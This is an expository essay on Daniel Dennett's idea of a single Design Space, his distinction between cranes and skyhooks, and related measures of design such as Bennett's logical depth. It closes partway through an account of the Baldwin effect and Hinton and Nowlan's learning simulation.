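# Dennett's Design Space, Cranes and Skyhooks: Evolution, Engineering and Artificial Intelligence in One Frame

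## The problem Dennett set out to solve

Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) was an American philosopher who directed the Center for Cognitive Studies at Tufts University and wrote mostly about consciousness and free will. In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea*, Dennett (1995) carried those interests into biology and took up an old dispute about where design comes from. He argued that all design, whether in animals, machines or ideas, ultimately comes from processes that had no mind or purpose. He pictured every possible design as a place in one Design Space. He used the word "cranes" for real products of evolution that speed up further design, and "skyhooks" for imagined help from outside the process.

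### A watch on the heath

Before Darwin, most European thinkers believed that mind came first. In 1690, John Locke tried to prove it by arguing that unthinking matter can no more produce a thinking being than nothing can produce matter, so something that thinks must have existed from eternity. As evidence, he appealed to the reader's own thoughts. Others reached the same conclusion from animals and plants. They argued that the parts of an eye fit together and serve a purpose, that accident does not produce such arrangements, and that somebody must therefore have designed them. Philosophers call this the Argument from Design. William Paley, an English clergyman, gave its most famous version in the first years of the nineteenth century. He argued that anyone who found a watch on a heath would conclude that it had a maker, and that living things are more intricate than watches.

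Dennett thinks Paley was half right. A watch is evidence of work, because somebody had to find out which arrangement of springs and wheels keeps time and reject the many that do not. Industry calls this work research and development (R and D), and it takes time and energy wherever it happens. Living things embody a great deal of it. Dennett borrows an example from the psychologist Richard Gregory: a hen that eats scrambled eggs can in effect unscramble them by laying fresh ones. This restores a kind of order that physical processes, left to themselves, only destroy, and no man-made machine could do it when Dennett wrote. Paley was wrong to suppose that only a mind could do such work, though nobody in his day had a convincing alternative.

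An objection to explaining design by a mind was already in print when Paley wrote. David Hume had held back his *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion* to escape persecution, and it came out in 1779, three years after his death. In it, the sceptic Philo asks what explains the designer. A mind able to plan a world is itself orderly, so it needs explaining at least as much as a watch does. Either it had a designer, who also had a designer, and so on without end, or the chain stops at a mind that has no explanation. But if the chain may stop there, why not one step earlier, at the material world? Dennett asks more bluntly who made God, if God made everything, and who made the Supergod who made God.

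Philo also tries out alternatives. Perhaps a finite stock of particles, shuffling forever, would eventually fall into an arrangement stable enough to last and to look designed. Hume did not believe this, and at the end of the book Philo concedes that the cause of the world's order probably bears some resemblance to a mind. On Dennett's reading, Hume had refuted the design argument but could not imagine anything to put in its place. The shuffling explanation is flawed because an arrangement with a serious defect falls apart and its matter returns to the general confusion, so later attempts cannot build on a nearly good result.

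### Small steps, kept and copied

Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859) filled that gap. He began with the economist Thomas Malthus's point that living things have more offspring than their surroundings can support. Even elephants, the slowest breeders Darwin knew of, would by his reckoning go from one pair to fifteen million in five centuries. He got the sum wrong in the first edition and later revised it, but any steady rate of increase eventually produces more animals than the surroundings can support. Many of those born therefore leave no young. Individuals also vary, and offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble their parents' contemporaries. If some variations affect who leaves young, the helpful ones will tend to become more common with each generation. Natural selection needs only variation, inheritance, and differential reproduction, which means that some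 individuals leave more offspring than others because of their traits.

Natural selection is powerful because it builds on earlier improvements. A combination lock with ten dials of ten digits has ten billion settings, and a thief who must get every digit right at once may have to try them all. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, the thief needs at most a hundred trials. In natural selection, copying likewise preserves each improvement, and later changes start from there. Dennett calls this the Principle of Accumulation of Design. The comparison is too favourable to evolution in one respect, because natural selection has no fixed target like the lock's combination and favours an intermediate form only if that form is useful at the time.

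This also removes the regress. Each step needs only what the previous one left behind, so nobody has to plan the last step before the first is taken. In 1868 an anonymous critic complained that Darwin had replaced Absolute Wisdom with "Absolute Ignorance" as the maker of living things, and Dennett thinks the critic described the theory exactly. Darwin did not explain where the first self-copying things came from; he started with life already there. Dennett also distinguishes two claims that are easy to confuse. He takes it to be beyond reasonable doubt that species evolved. In 1995 he allowed that a person could still respectably question whether natural selection has the power to explain how they evolved, though he thought the burden of proof on the doubter had become immense.

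Darwin's theory had another gap because he knew nothing of genes. He supposed that offspring blend their parents' traits, but blending would eventually average away every useful variation. Gregor Mendel's work on heredity, which appeared in 1865 but went almost unread until about 1900, supplied the missing idea of units that pass from parent to child without blending.

Biologists distinguish an organism's genotype, the genetic recipe it inherits, from its phenotype, the body and behaviour that develop when the recipe meets an environment. Identical twins who grow up apart share a genotype but may differ a good deal in phenotype. Selection acts on phenotypes while reproduction copies genotypes, and the relation between the two is not always straightforward. Dennett imagines a species whose genes can yield tusks of twenty or forty centimetres but, because of how the recipe works, never thirty.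 Thirty would look like an obvious option to an engineer, even though the species cannot produce it. Anyone who predicts what evolution will produce by working out the best design therefore has to check that evolution can reach that design.

### A procedure that needs no understanding

Dennett restates Darwin's discovery in terms of algorithms, a concept that mathematicians made precise only in the 1930s. He uses the word to mean a mechanical procedure that reliably yields a certain sort of result whenever something carries it out. Long division, for example, works equally well in pencil or on a chip because its power lies in the logic of the steps, a property Dennett calls "substrate neutrality". Each step is also simple enough for someone who has no idea what the whole procedure is for.

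An algorithm may involve chance. Someone dividing 326 by 47 who is unsure whether it goes in six times or seven can pick a digit at random, check it and correct it. A knockout coin-tossing tournament depends entirely on chance. If 1,024 people enter, one of them will have won ten tosses in a row after ten rounds, though the odds against any particular entrant doing so are 1,023 to one. Someone had to win, but it could have been anyone, and the winner is no more likely than anybody else to win an eleventh toss. A tennis tournament with the same draw tends to be won by a strong player, who will probably do well again the next week. Natural selection is like the tennis tournament in that real advantages make a difference in the long run despite bad luck, but human beings were not its goal, just as the coin-tossing tournament was not designed to produce its particular champion.

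Dennett admits that any process can be treated as an algorithm, even surf sorting sand grains on a beach, so saying that evolution is algorithmic rules out very little. Evolution also only tends to produce well-adapted things; it does not guarantee wings in the way that long division guarantees a quotient. His main claim is that no step in the history of life needed intelligent supervision, and that mindless steps are enough to explain the antelope's speed and the eagle's wing in the time available. The second part of that claim is empirical. By his account, most controversies over Darwinism come down to how much such processes could actually do.

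Computer scientists distinguish procedures that guarantee a result from those that are only likely to produce one. Chess has, in principle, a perfect procedure. A player could draw the tree of every possible game, mark each ending as a win for White, a win for Black or a draw, and work backwards. A position with White to move counts as won for White if at least one move leads to a position already marked as won for White; a position with Black to move counts as won for White only if every move does. Once the marks reach the opening position, White knows what to play. No step takes any insight, but the procedure is useless because the number of possible games is Vast. Dennett uses the capitalised word, short for "Very-much-more-than-astronomically", for finite numbers far larger than the number of particles in the observable universe.

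A practical chess program can instead use heuristic search, which explores only a small part of the tree, chosen by rules of thumb. Suppose there are thirty legal moves at every turn. Looking ahead two moves for each side gives 30 × 30 × 30 × 30, or 810,000 lines of play. If the program scores each move by a crude measure, such as the value of the pieces it leaves on the board, and follows only the five best at every turn, 625 lines remain. It will sometimes discard a brilliant sacrifice, because a sacrifice looks like a loss at first, but it will usually do well enough. The chess programs on Dennett's old laptop were guaranteed only to make legal moves, yet they had never lost to him.

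A heuristic program is still an algorithm in Dennett's sense, because it reliably carries out a risky search. He thinks organisms also rely on risky procedures. The procedures that built their bodies, and that run in their brains if they have brains, worked well enough for every one of their ancestors to leave offspring. That good record doesn't prove that the procedures are the best available or that they will keep working if conditions change.

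### The book and its first readers

Dennett wrote for people outside biology. In his preface he complained that other scholars had ignored arguments of his that he thought unanswerable, so this time he would tell a story. He sets out Darwin's idea in the first part of the book, defends it against challenges from within biology in the second, and applies it to the human mind, language and morality in the third. He compares the idea to "universal acid", a liquid from schoolboy legend that eats through any container, because he thinks biologists' explanation of design cannot be confined to biology.

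The evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith reviewed the book in The New York Review of Books in November 1995 and gave a good short statement of its thesis, that evolution by natural selection is an algorithmic process that can produce adaptations without intelligence. He also reported that Dennett stopped putting off the book because of the hostility and ignorance about evolution that eminent cognitive scientists showed when Steven Pinker and Paul Bloom gave a paper at MIT in 1989. The paper argued that the human capacity for language needs a Darwinian explanation, just as any other organ does.

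Maynard Smith agreed with nearly all of it. He even held that explorers on Mars who met a thing with eyes and legs could not tell whether it had evolved or was a robot without finding out where it came from. He had reservations about memes, Richard Dawkins's word for ideas that spread by copying from mind to mind. Genetics has Mendel's laws, but nobody knows the equivalent rules for memes. Maynard Smith was not a neutral judge, since he had been an aircraft engineer before he was a biologist and had spent most of his career asking what the parts of animals are for. Dennett also names him in the preface among the people who had answered questions and clarified his thinking.

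Other early reactions ranged from warm to furious. Publishers Weekly called the book a "grand, provocative, gripping synthesis", and a columnist in Times Higher Education's *Speaking Volumes* (1997), who had read it during a long illness, said it had changed their life. Maynard Smith had called the linguist Noam Chomsky's remarks on evolution baffling, and Chomsky protested in a letter to The New York Review of Books that the phrase at issue was a truism in context. Dennett had accused the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould at length of looking for a way out of Darwin's algorithm. Maynard Smith, who did not admire Gould's theories, said only that Dennett might be right about the motive. Gould (1997) replied in *Darwinian Fundamentalism*, criticising what he saw as an excessive readiness to treat the features of organisms as adaptations.

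Gould and Dennett both thought that wings had come about without a designer like Paley's watchmaker, but they disagreed about how much of the work natural selection had done. Dennett extended his account from wings to minds and the things minds make, and he called artificial intelligence "a quite direct descendant of Darwin's idea". If minds and machines come from the same kind of work as wings, that raises the question of what follows about machines that think.

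## Dennett's case for one Design Space

Dennett's view of thinking machines follows from a claim about designed things in general. He holds that "there is only one Design Space" and that everything actual in it is connected with everything else. He argues for this in two chapters some fifty pages apart, and never as a formal proof. Put in order, the argument runs like this:

1. Design takes work (R and D), in hens as much as in watches.
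2. That work costs time and energy, while copying a finished design is cheap.
3. So most of the design in any new thing probably came from earlier designs by copying.
4. Human beings, along with their talent for designing, are products of this process.
5. So the things humans design grow from the same tree as humans do.

Conclusion: organisms and artifacts belong to a single Design Space.

The third step is the Principle of Accumulation of Design. The combination lock illustrated one part of it. The other part puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that a design arose independently. A biologist who finds an unknown bird on a remote island assumes that it is related to other birds. Logically, all the life in South America could have arisen separately from life elsewhere, but anyone who believed that would have to show it piece by piece. The principle still allows for reinvention, since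 eyes have evolved independently dozens of times.

Most of the resistance is to the fourth step. Someone might accept it for human bodies and still think that human minds do creative things no mindless process could have led to. Dennett admits that there may be such a break, but spends much of the rest of the book arguing that there isn't. The fifth step also needs care. A biologist who ignored webs could not tell whether a spider's genes were any good, because the web is part of the spider's normal equipment. Dennett borrows Richard Dawkins's term for this, the "extended phenotype", and treats books as part of ours. But people worked out the shape of a rake, or copied it from older rakes, rather than getting it from their DNA. If the fifth step means only that there would be no rakes without human evolution, it is hard to dispute. Dennett also wants to claim that people worked out the shape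 by the same kind of process as evolution, and that claim depends on his account of minds.

### The clam and the clam-rake

Dennett asks which would excite Paley more if he found it on a deserted beach on an alien planet, a clam or a clam-rake, the tool people use to dig clams out of the sand. Dennett says the rake, because before a planet can make a clam-rake it has to make a clam-rake-maker, which is far more designed than a clam.

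In the old picture of the world, God stood at the top and design came down from Him. Dennett keeps the vertical scale but uses it to measure how much design has gone into a thing. Minds are still near the top, but as late products of the design process rather than its source, and the things minds make count as "more designed still". He knows this sounds odd, and he agrees that a paper clip is, in one obvious sense, trivial beside any living thing.

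The ranking is right as a measure of what each object reveals about the planet. A clam is evidence of clams, whereas a clam-rake is evidence of clams and of somebody who digs for them. But the same reasoning can't show how much design is in the rake. It would also rank a footprint as better designed than a foot, which nobody believes, because a planet must have feet before it can have footprints.

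Another difficulty is that people are not descended from clams. The rake's history includes all the R and D that went into human beings, so in a clear sense more work lies behind a rake than behind its maker. But that history doesn't include the work that went into the clam's shell and muscles after the two lineages split. Ranking the rake above the clam would require comparing amounts of work on separate branches of the tree, and Dennett says later in the book that we can't expect to find a scale for doing so.

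### Drift and lifting

Dennett models Design Space on the imaginary Library of Mendel, which holds every possible genome written in the four letters of DNA. A lineage moves from one volume to another as copying errors change its genome. Biologists call this movement random genetic drift when it is due to chance alone.

Random changes tend to accumulate and carry a lineage away from where it started. They almost never cancel out, because the space has so many directions. Suppose a genome a million letters long has picked up a hundred random changes. The chance that the next change hits one of those hundred places is 1 in 10,000, and only one of the three possible replacements restores the original letter. So the chance that it undoes an earlier change is about 1 in 30,000.

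Drift doesn't amount to design, though. A lineage that only drifts gets worse, because most copying errors make no difference and most of the others do harm. Dennett compares these errors to changing single letters in *Moby Dick*. Readers would miss most of the changes, and nearly all the ones they noticed would spoil a sentence. Improving the book by changing one letter is possible but very hard. Dennett calls movement that improves a design "lifting". Natural selection produces it largely by discarding failures, so real lineages change more slowly than copying errors alone would allow.

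Dennett uses this to answer an old complaint that evolution has not had enough time to do its work. If "work" means changing letters, there has been far more time than evolution needed. The complaint has force only if "work" means design, so a sceptic who makes it has already granted that a thing can have more or less design. That is a fair reply, but the Darwinian then needs a measure of design as much as the sceptic does.

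### Forced moves and historical accidents

Lifting means finding good solutions to problems, and some problems have only one. In chess, a move is forced when every other legal move loses at once. Dennett thinks life has forced moves too. A living thing must take in energy and materials, because complicated molecules break down and need replacing. It must also have a boundary of some sort, since a thing that tried to preserve everything around it would waste its effort. Eyes are nearly forced for animals that move about in clear air or water, though plants live without them.

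Other regularities are accidents that persisted. Early typewriters jammed when neighbouring keys were struck in quick succession, so their makers separated letters that often occur together. By the time jamming stopped being a problem, millions of people had learned the QWERTY layout, so it stayed. Dennett calls such reasons shallow, because they hold only for those who share the history.

Dennett's clearest example contrasts numbers with numerals. If astronomers made contact with intelligent aliens, nobody should be surprised to find them using our arithmetic, because arithmetic is right and the alternatives are not. The artificial intelligence pioneer Marvin Minsky gave a further reason. Very few simple computing processes do anything interesting, so a search through them that finds something like arithmetic has almost certainly found arithmetic itself. It would be more surprising if the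 aliens counted in tens, since we probably do so because we have ten fingers, and the Maya counted in twenties. If the aliens wrote "5" for five, we would know that they had been in touch with us, or with someone who had, because any other squiggle would do as well and the number of possible squiggles is Vast.

The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey applied a similar test to human works. If he had to destroy Newton's *Principia*, Chaucer's *Canterbury Tales*, Mozart's *Don Giovanni* or the Eiffel Tower, he would give up the *Principia*, because somebody else would have made the same discoveries within a few years, but nobody else would have written *Don Giovanni*. Dennett accepts the contrast but thinks Humphrey undervalues the method Newton used. A method that leads to one discovery may lead to others, so losing the method could be worse than losing the discovery.

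### How to recognise a copy

Forced moves matter to the argument because they are the main exception to a rule for detecting copies. Two people who each pick twenty letters at random have a chance of 1 in 26<sup>20</sup>, or about 1 in 2 × 10<sup>28</sup>, of picking the same string, so if two people produce matching strings, one copied the other or both copied a third source. But two people who both write that 7 × 8 = 56 may have worked it out independently, because only one answer is correct.

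The rule behind this is the law of likelihood, which the philosopher of biology Elliott Sober (2017) states in *Darwin's phylogenetic reasoning*. An observation favours one hypothesis over another if it is more probable under the first. Suppose copyists make no mistakes, so that copying guarantees a match. For the random letters, a match is then about 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> times more probable with copying than without. For the multiplication, the ratio is about one, so a match is no evidence either way. Most real cases fall between these. If a problem has five equally good solutions, a shared solution favours copying by five to one. Ten unconnected features of that kind would favour it by 5<sup>10</sup>, or nearly ten million, to one.

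According to Sober (2024), in *Common Ancestry*, Darwin reasoned in much the same way. He took similarities between species as evidence of a shared ancestor, but thought useful similarities were weak evidence and useless or harmful ones stronger. Mammals have ear bones that correspond to bones in the jaws of reptiles. An ear did not have to be built from those bones, so the correspondence suggests inheritance.

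Courts apply the same principle to plagiarism and industrial espionage. If the inside of a new machine looks suspiciously like a rival's, its maker has to produce blueprints, failed models and memos to show that it did the work independently. Dennett had heard that the publishers of *Who's Who* plant a few invented people among the real ones. A competitor could list the same real people through its own research, but listing the invented ones would show that it had copied.

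Scholars of ancient texts had perfected the method by Darwin's day. Plato's dialogues were lost for about a thousand years and were recovered as imperfect copies of copies. Editors worked out which manuscripts had a recent common source by noting which mistakes they shared. One set of errors almost certainly arose because a scribe taking dictation pronounced Greek differently from the person reading aloud. The method can mislead, and later researchers used computers to show that the nineteenth-century family tree of the Plato manuscripts was much too simple.

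A good design can also be evidence of copying, provided it is particular enough. In 1988 a classicist sent the historian of astronomy Otto Neugebauer a photograph of a scrap of Greek papyrus with a column of numbers. Neugebauer worked out the differences from line to line and recognised part of a Babylonian table of the moon's positions. People had kept the table because it was excellent, but anyone using another method would have got slightly different numbers. So the test for copying is how many other solutions would have worked as well, and a design's usefulness is only a rough guide to that. In a reply published by the National Humanities Center (2010), Sober allows that some adaptive similarities are strong evidence of common ancestry.

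A match does not always show copying. Strangers write "Thank you for your email", which has twenty letters, every day without copying each other, because English is not a random string. Biology has the same problem. *On universal common ancestry, sequence similarity, and phylogenetic structure* warns that common descent is a hypothesis to explain the similarity biologists observe. The demands of a protein's job might make unrelated sequences more alike. Helgeson (2016), in *Modus Darwin reconsidered*, goes further and argues that inferring common ancestry directly from similarity could not support Darwin's conclusions, and that Darwin did not reason that way.

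Even sound evidence that something was copied does not prove that it was inherited through ordinary descent. Dennett reports that a mite that feeds on fruit flies may have carried a piece of DNA from one species of fly into the egg of another. He expects such transfers to be rare in nature. Similar transfers happen all the time between workshops and between books, so the history of artifacts looks less like a tree than the history of animals does.

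### Can anyone measure design?

Dennett says nobody has yet produced a measure of design that meets every need. He relies on intuitions that he admits are unreliable, such as that a car contains more design than a bicycle, and a shark more than an amoeba. Counting parts is not an adequate measure, because good design is sometimes simple. He admires the British Seagull outboard motor, for example, for leaving out whatever might break.

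Counting the work that went into a thing is also a problematic measure, because the amount depends on the route taken. Dennett illustrates this with a story about the mathematician John von Neumann, who was asked how far a bird flies as it goes back and forth at 120 miles an hour between two approaching trains. The trains start a hundred miles apart and travel at thirty and twenty miles an hour, so they meet after two hours and the bird flies 240 miles. Von Neumann answered almost at once, but he had added up every leg of the flight and was embarrassed to learn that there was an easier way. Two eyes that see equally well may likewise have taken very different amounts of R and D, and a lineage without eyes has not failed if it never faced the problem that eyes solve. Dennett concludes that Design Space has no single summit.

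The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in *Review of Darwin's Dangerous Idea by Daniel C. Dennett*, thought this left a large gap. Dennett agrees with Dawkins that natural selection explains how "organized complexity" arises from simplicity. But biologists have used various measures of complexity, including the number of genes, cells and cell types, and Mitchell found it unclear which of these selection is supposed to explain. She added that even with an agreed measure, the theory could not predict under what conditions complexity will increase or how long the increase will take.

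The physicist Charles Bennett offers a serious candidate for such a measure. In *Complexity in the Universe*, he asks what increases when living things develop out of dead matter. It can't be stored energy, since a vat of nitroglycerine has more free energy than a human body. It also can't be information in the usual technical sense. Computer scientists measure the information in a string of symbols by the length of the shortest program that prints it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. On that measure, random strings are the most complex, because no program much shorter than a random string can print it.

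Bennett proposes to measure a program's running time instead. If the shortest program for a string is its most plausible explanation, the number of steps that program takes is the length of the string's most plausible history. He calls this number the string's logical depth. A million zeros are shallow because a short program prints them quickly. A million coin tosses are also shallow, because a program that contains them can print them quickly. The second million digits of pi look just as random, but the obvious short program has to work through the first million to reach them. They may well be deep, though Bennett notes that this is unproven. *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023) recounts his early suggestion that the most probable explanation of a natural DNA sequence is an extremely long evolution.

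For the exact definition, imagine a computer that takes a series of coin tosses as its program. Let P(x) be the chance that it prints the string x and then stops, and P<sub>t</sub>(x) the chance that it does so within t steps. Then x is t deep with b bits of confidence if

P<sub>t</sub>(x) / P(x) < 2<sup>−b</sup>

If b is 20, quick programs account for less than about a millionth of the total chance of producing x. A quick origin for x is then less credible than a fair coin landing tails twenty times in a row.

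Logical depth fits the first three steps of Dennett's argument very well. Bennett proves that a fast process is very unlikely to turn a shallow object into a deep one, a result he calls the slow growth law. This is a mathematical version of the claim that design takes work. Copying, however, adds hardly any depth. In *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012), he considers a flask of sterile broth. Thermodynamics allows the broth to turn into bacteria by itself, but the slow growth law makes this extremely improbable. If one bacterium is added, the flask soon fills with bacteria, but it ends up scarcely deeper than it was with one. *Organized Complexity* (2016) applies the law to biological, cultural and technological evolution, the same range Dennett wants to cover.

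Bennett has an example similar to Dennett's clam-rake, the pull-tab of a beer can that he had picked up outside the hotel where he was speaking. He said that the pull-tab was worthless, but so implausible without a long evolution behind it that it probably made the ground it lay on nearly as deep as the civilisation that produced the beer. When someone in the audience asked how it compared with the Alhambra, the medieval palace in Granada, he answered that the Alhambra was deeper, "but maybe not much".

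The remark about the ground also shows why logical depth is not a measure of design. Nobody designed the ground, but it became logically deep because evidence of a long history lay on it. Bennett left function out on purpose because he wanted a measure that would count fossils and dead bodies as complex. Design in Dennett's sense always has a function. A watch with a snapped spring can't tell the time, yet it is about as deep as one that runs.

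Depth doesn't measure the actual amount of R and D either. It depends on the shortest plausible history, so two identical eyes have the same depth however much R and D went into each. An old rock can be shallow because a computer could reproduce its uneventful past quickly. A rival measure, thermodynamic depth, depends on what actually happened, but an igneous rock scores high on it because of all the heat the rock lost. Crutchfield and Shalizi (1998), in *Thermodynamic Depth of Causal States*, call this measure "appealing but flawed", partly because the result depends on which large-scale states one chooses to distinguish.

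Logical depth also has a practical drawback, because no program can compute it in general. A string that looks random may be the output of a short program that nobody has run for long enough. *Image Characterization and Classification by Physical Complexity* (2010) gets round this by compressing a file and timing its decompression, which may help to sort pictures but is far from enough to compare a shark with an amoeba. *A Unified Paradigm of Organized Complexity and Semantic Information Theory* (2016) objects that some highly organised things have little depth, because their organisation lies in what a description of them has to contain rather than in how long they take to compute.

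### What "one space" means without a measure

Even without a scale for measuring design, the claim that there is one Design Space could still mean that all designs have a common descent, which the numbered argument supports. Every organism known on Earth belongs to one tree of life, and every human artifact came from members of one species in that tree, usually by way of earlier artifacts. The argument depends on its fourth step, so a reader who thinks human minds have some source outside evolution will not accept it.

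It could also mean that the same methods of inference work on organisms and artifacts. They do, and the plagiarism cases and the Plato manuscripts are good evidence of this. But the methods also work on things that nobody would call designed. Bennett mentions the fragments of a piece of glass smashed with a hammer, whose broken surfaces match in great detail. We can infer from the match that the fragments were once joined, exactly as we infer plagiarism from matching texts. So the shared methods can reveal a common history, but they don't show that organisms and artifacts form a special class.

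On the most ambitious reading, Design Space has a real geometry, with distances and heights. One can count the letters at which two genomes in the Library of Mendel differ, but such differences accumulate through genetic drift. Dennett cares more about accessibility, or how easily a lineage can get from one point to another. This depends on the means available. Plants that glow in the dark were out of reach until genetic engineers gave them firefly genes. Accessibility also depends on direction, since one mutation can ruin an eye but no single mutation can build one. It is therefore not a distance in the mathematical sense, which must be the same both ways.

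Dennett tries to connect the region of organisms to the region of artifacts with a second library, the Library of Babel, which he takes from a story by Jorge Luis Borges and which holds every possible book. It contains the Library of Mendel, because a genome written out in letters is a book. He then says that the Library of Mendel "contains" much of the Library of Babel in return, because the people who write books have genomes. The quotation marks are his, and they are necessary because this second relation is one of descent. An animal with a certain genome wrote *Hamlet*, but the play is not a volume in the Library of Mendel.

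Forced moves give the spatial picture some support. Dennett would expect aliens to arrive at our arithmetic even though they share no ancestor with us, so some solutions can evidently be reached from many starting points. But forced moves don't show how far apart two solutions are, or which is higher. We can still compare the speeds of two processes by giving them the same problem and starting point and seeing which solves it sooner.

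## What counts as a crane and what counts as a skyhook

Cranes, in Dennett's sense, make design faster, so when judging them, comparing speeds matters more than measuring how much design a thing contains.

Dennett took the opposite term, "skyhook", from the Oxford English Dictionary. In the dictionary's earliest example, from 1915, an aeroplane pilot ordered to stay aloft in one place for another hour replies that his machine has no skyhooks. Dennett defines a skyhook as a "mind-first" force, power or process, which would be an exception to the principle that all design ultimately comes from "mindless, motiveless mechanicity". He defines a crane as "a subprocess or special feature of a design process" that demonstrably allows "the local speeding up of the basic, slow process of natural selection" and is demonstrably itself a "predictable (or retrospectively explicable)" product of that basic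 process.

A crane must speed up further design and be explained by the basic process of natural selection, and a thing can meet either condition without the other. Natural selection explains an eagle's wing, but the wing is not a crane unless it makes further design faster. A guardian spirit that slipped useful mutations into eggs would make design much faster, but it would be a skyhook, because nothing in the basic process explains the spirit. Natural selection is the slow process that cranes speed up, and is itself neither a crane nor a skyhook. Readers often miss this. Gert Korthof (1998), in an online review of the book, contrasts skyhooks, which invoke the supernatural, with cranes, which "invoke natural processes". On that reading, every natural process that explains design is a crane, whether or not it speeds design up.

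Dennett takes the image of the crane from building sites. Builders sometimes need a small crane to set up a big one, which could then help put up an even bigger one. They seldom go past the first step, but Dennett sees no limit in principle to the number of cranes that could work in series. Real cranes are expensive, and builders have to assemble them on firm ground from available parts. Evolution's cranes likewise have to arise from whatever earlier processes have left behind.

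Dennett's grandest example of a crane is the brain of Johann Sebastian Bach, which he describes as "cranes, made of cranes, made of cranes". Bach considered only a minute fraction of the possible pieces of music and wasted little time on hopeless ones. He was lucky to have the genes of a musical family and to grow up where there was so much good music to learn from. The example shows how very slow processes could lead to a very fast one, but not whether each new crane arrives sooner than the last.

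### Sex, genetic engineering and merged cells

According to Dennett, biologists generally agree that sex is a crane. When two useful mutations arise in different members of a sexual species, a single offspring can inherit one from each parent. In an asexual species, an organism can't have both until both have occurred in its own line of descent.

But this advantage can't be the reason sex evolved. A sexual parent passes on only half its genes to each offspring and has the trouble and risk of finding a mate. Selection acts on who leaves more young now, so faster improvement in the distant future can't make up for these disadvantages. Sex must have had some more immediate benefit, and biologists have several competing ideas about what it was. A crane can therefore arise for reasons unrelated to speeding up design, although the speedup may help explain why it has lasted.

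People developed genetic engineering to redesign organisms, and they can now make organisms that would never have evolved in the ordinary way. It is clearly fast, but it is a crane only if the engineers are themselves products of slower evolution. If creationists were right about human origins, or if human minds had some source outside evolution, the same technique would get its power from a skyhook. Whether something is a crane can therefore depend on its history as well as on how it works.

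It is less clear whether merged cells count as a crane. Life began at least 3.5 billion years ago, and for about two billion years it consisted entirely of simple single cells such as bacteria. Then some of these cells began living permanently inside others, which biologists call endosymbiosis. The result was the eukaryotic cell, which has a nucleus and other specialised internal parts. Animals, plants and fungi are made of eukaryotic cells. Mitochondria, the parts that use oxygen to release energy, are descended from the cells that moved inside.

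A merger of this kind combines two designs that selection has already produced, which largely explains where the new cell's abilities came from. It is harder to show that the merger sped up evolution. Dennett says that the new internal parts opened up the regions of Design Space that living things occupy today. The philosopher of biology Griffiths, in *Beyond the Baldwin Effect*, similarly says that changing one letter of DNA in a eukaryotic cell can have many effects that the same change could not have in a bacterium. Both remarks are about what evolution could reach, not how fast it got there. By Dennett's dates, the first many-celled organisms appeared some 700 million years after the merger. That may have been quick, but we have no case in which the cells stayed apart to compare it with.

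### Good and greedy reductionism

Dennett also uses cranes to criticize some explanations that involve no miracle. "Reductionism", usually a term of abuse, means explaining one level of things by a lower one, such as biology by chemistry. He thinks any sane person accepts a mild version of it, since Supreme Court judges are subject to gravity like everything else. Probably nobody accepts the absurd version, in which a critic would compare Keats and Shelley at the molecular level.

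Dennett distinguishes good reductionists, who expect to explain all design without skyhooks, from greedy reductionists, who expect to do it without cranes as well. Someone who explained Bach's *St Matthew Passion* purely by natural selection acting on genes would be a greedy reductionist. The explanation would contain nothing supernatural, but it would leave out Bach's training, nearly two thousand years of Christianity, and the much older human culture in which Christianity arose. Dennett objects to the desire for a simple theory only when it is so strong that people misdescribe the facts.

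### The Baldwin effect

The American psychologist James Mark Baldwin found one crane while looking for a skyhook. He was an enthusiastic Darwinian, but it troubled him that Darwin's theory gave the mind such a small part in evolution. In 1896 he proposed that animals could guide the later evolution of their species by what they learned to do.

Radick recounts in *The Baldwin Effect and the Potentialities for Thoughtful Darwinism around 1900* that the palaeontologist Henry Fairfield Osborn and the comparative psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan also published the idea that year. All three men wanted a way out of a dispute about heredity. Followers of Lamarck held that offspring inherit what their parents acquire during life, and the zoologist August Weismann had recently made a strong case that they do not. Griffiths suspects that Baldwin's interest in the idea had a good deal to do with getting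 credit for it. Osborn's paper came out eleven days before Baldwin's. Baldwin pointed out that he had used the name "organic selection" in an 1895 book, but there it meant ordinary learning by trial and error.

The palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson gave the effect its present name in 1953, and Radick quotes his account of it in three steps:

1. Individuals adjust to their surroundings in ways that help them survive but that their offspring do not inherit.
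2. Genetic variations turn up that produce similar characteristics.
3. Natural selection spreads those variations, so that a characteristic each individual once had to acquire becomes inborn.

Suppose that some shore birds have to learn to open a new kind of shellfish by striking it at the hinge. Chicks don't inherit this skill, so every generation has to learn it again. But a few chicks hatch with a slight tendency to peck at hinges, and these learn sooner, eat better and leave more young. After many generations, chicks may hatch already striking at the hinge, even though they inherited nothing that their parents learned. In Morgan's phrase, learned habits are only the "foster-parents or nurses" of inherited ones. The learned habits keep a population alive until suitable genes appear.

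Learning matters most when a behaviour is useless until all of it is in place. Papineau explains that the parts of such a behaviour may depend on separate genes, and it is hard to see how selection could favour any of those genes before an animal has them all. Dennett pictures the one good way of wiring a brain as a telephone pole in a desert, where height stands for fitness. An animal one gene away from the pole is no fitter than one far away. But if animals can change their wiring at random during life, and stop when they hit on the good one, those born near the pole will tend to find it sooner, so in effect the pole becomes the top of a hill. *Cooperation as well as learning* (2024), a commentary on the best-known model of the effect, says that learning gives value to part of a set of genes that would otherwise be worthless until complete.

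Dennett's version of the Baldwin effect needs only blind trial and error and some ability to recognise success. Baldwin would have described it less mechanically, because he believed that consciousness ran through all organic life.

### Hinton and Nowlan's simulation

The model comes from Hinton and Nowlan's *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (1987). They imagined an organism with a small network of nerve cells that has twenty possible connections. Only one arrangement is useful, and getting nineteen connections right is no better than getting none right. A separate gene controls each connection and comes in three forms. One form sets the connection correctly, another sets it wrongly, and the third is plastic, meaning that the organism can switch the connection on or off during its life.

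Belew (1990), in *Evolution, Learning, and Culture*, gives the exact settings. The population had 1,000 organisms. At the start, 25 per cent of the genes were correct, 25 per cent wrong and 50 per cent plastic. Each organism had up to 1,000 trials, and in each trial it set all its switches at random. If it hit on the good arrangement it stopped there. An organism that succeeded with *n* trials left had a fitness of

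1 + 19*n*/1000

so a lifelong failure scored 1 and an organism born with all twenty connections right scored 20. Fitter organisms mated more often. Each offspring got some of its genes from one parent and the rest from the other, in their original form, whatever the parents' switches had been doing. There were no mutations.

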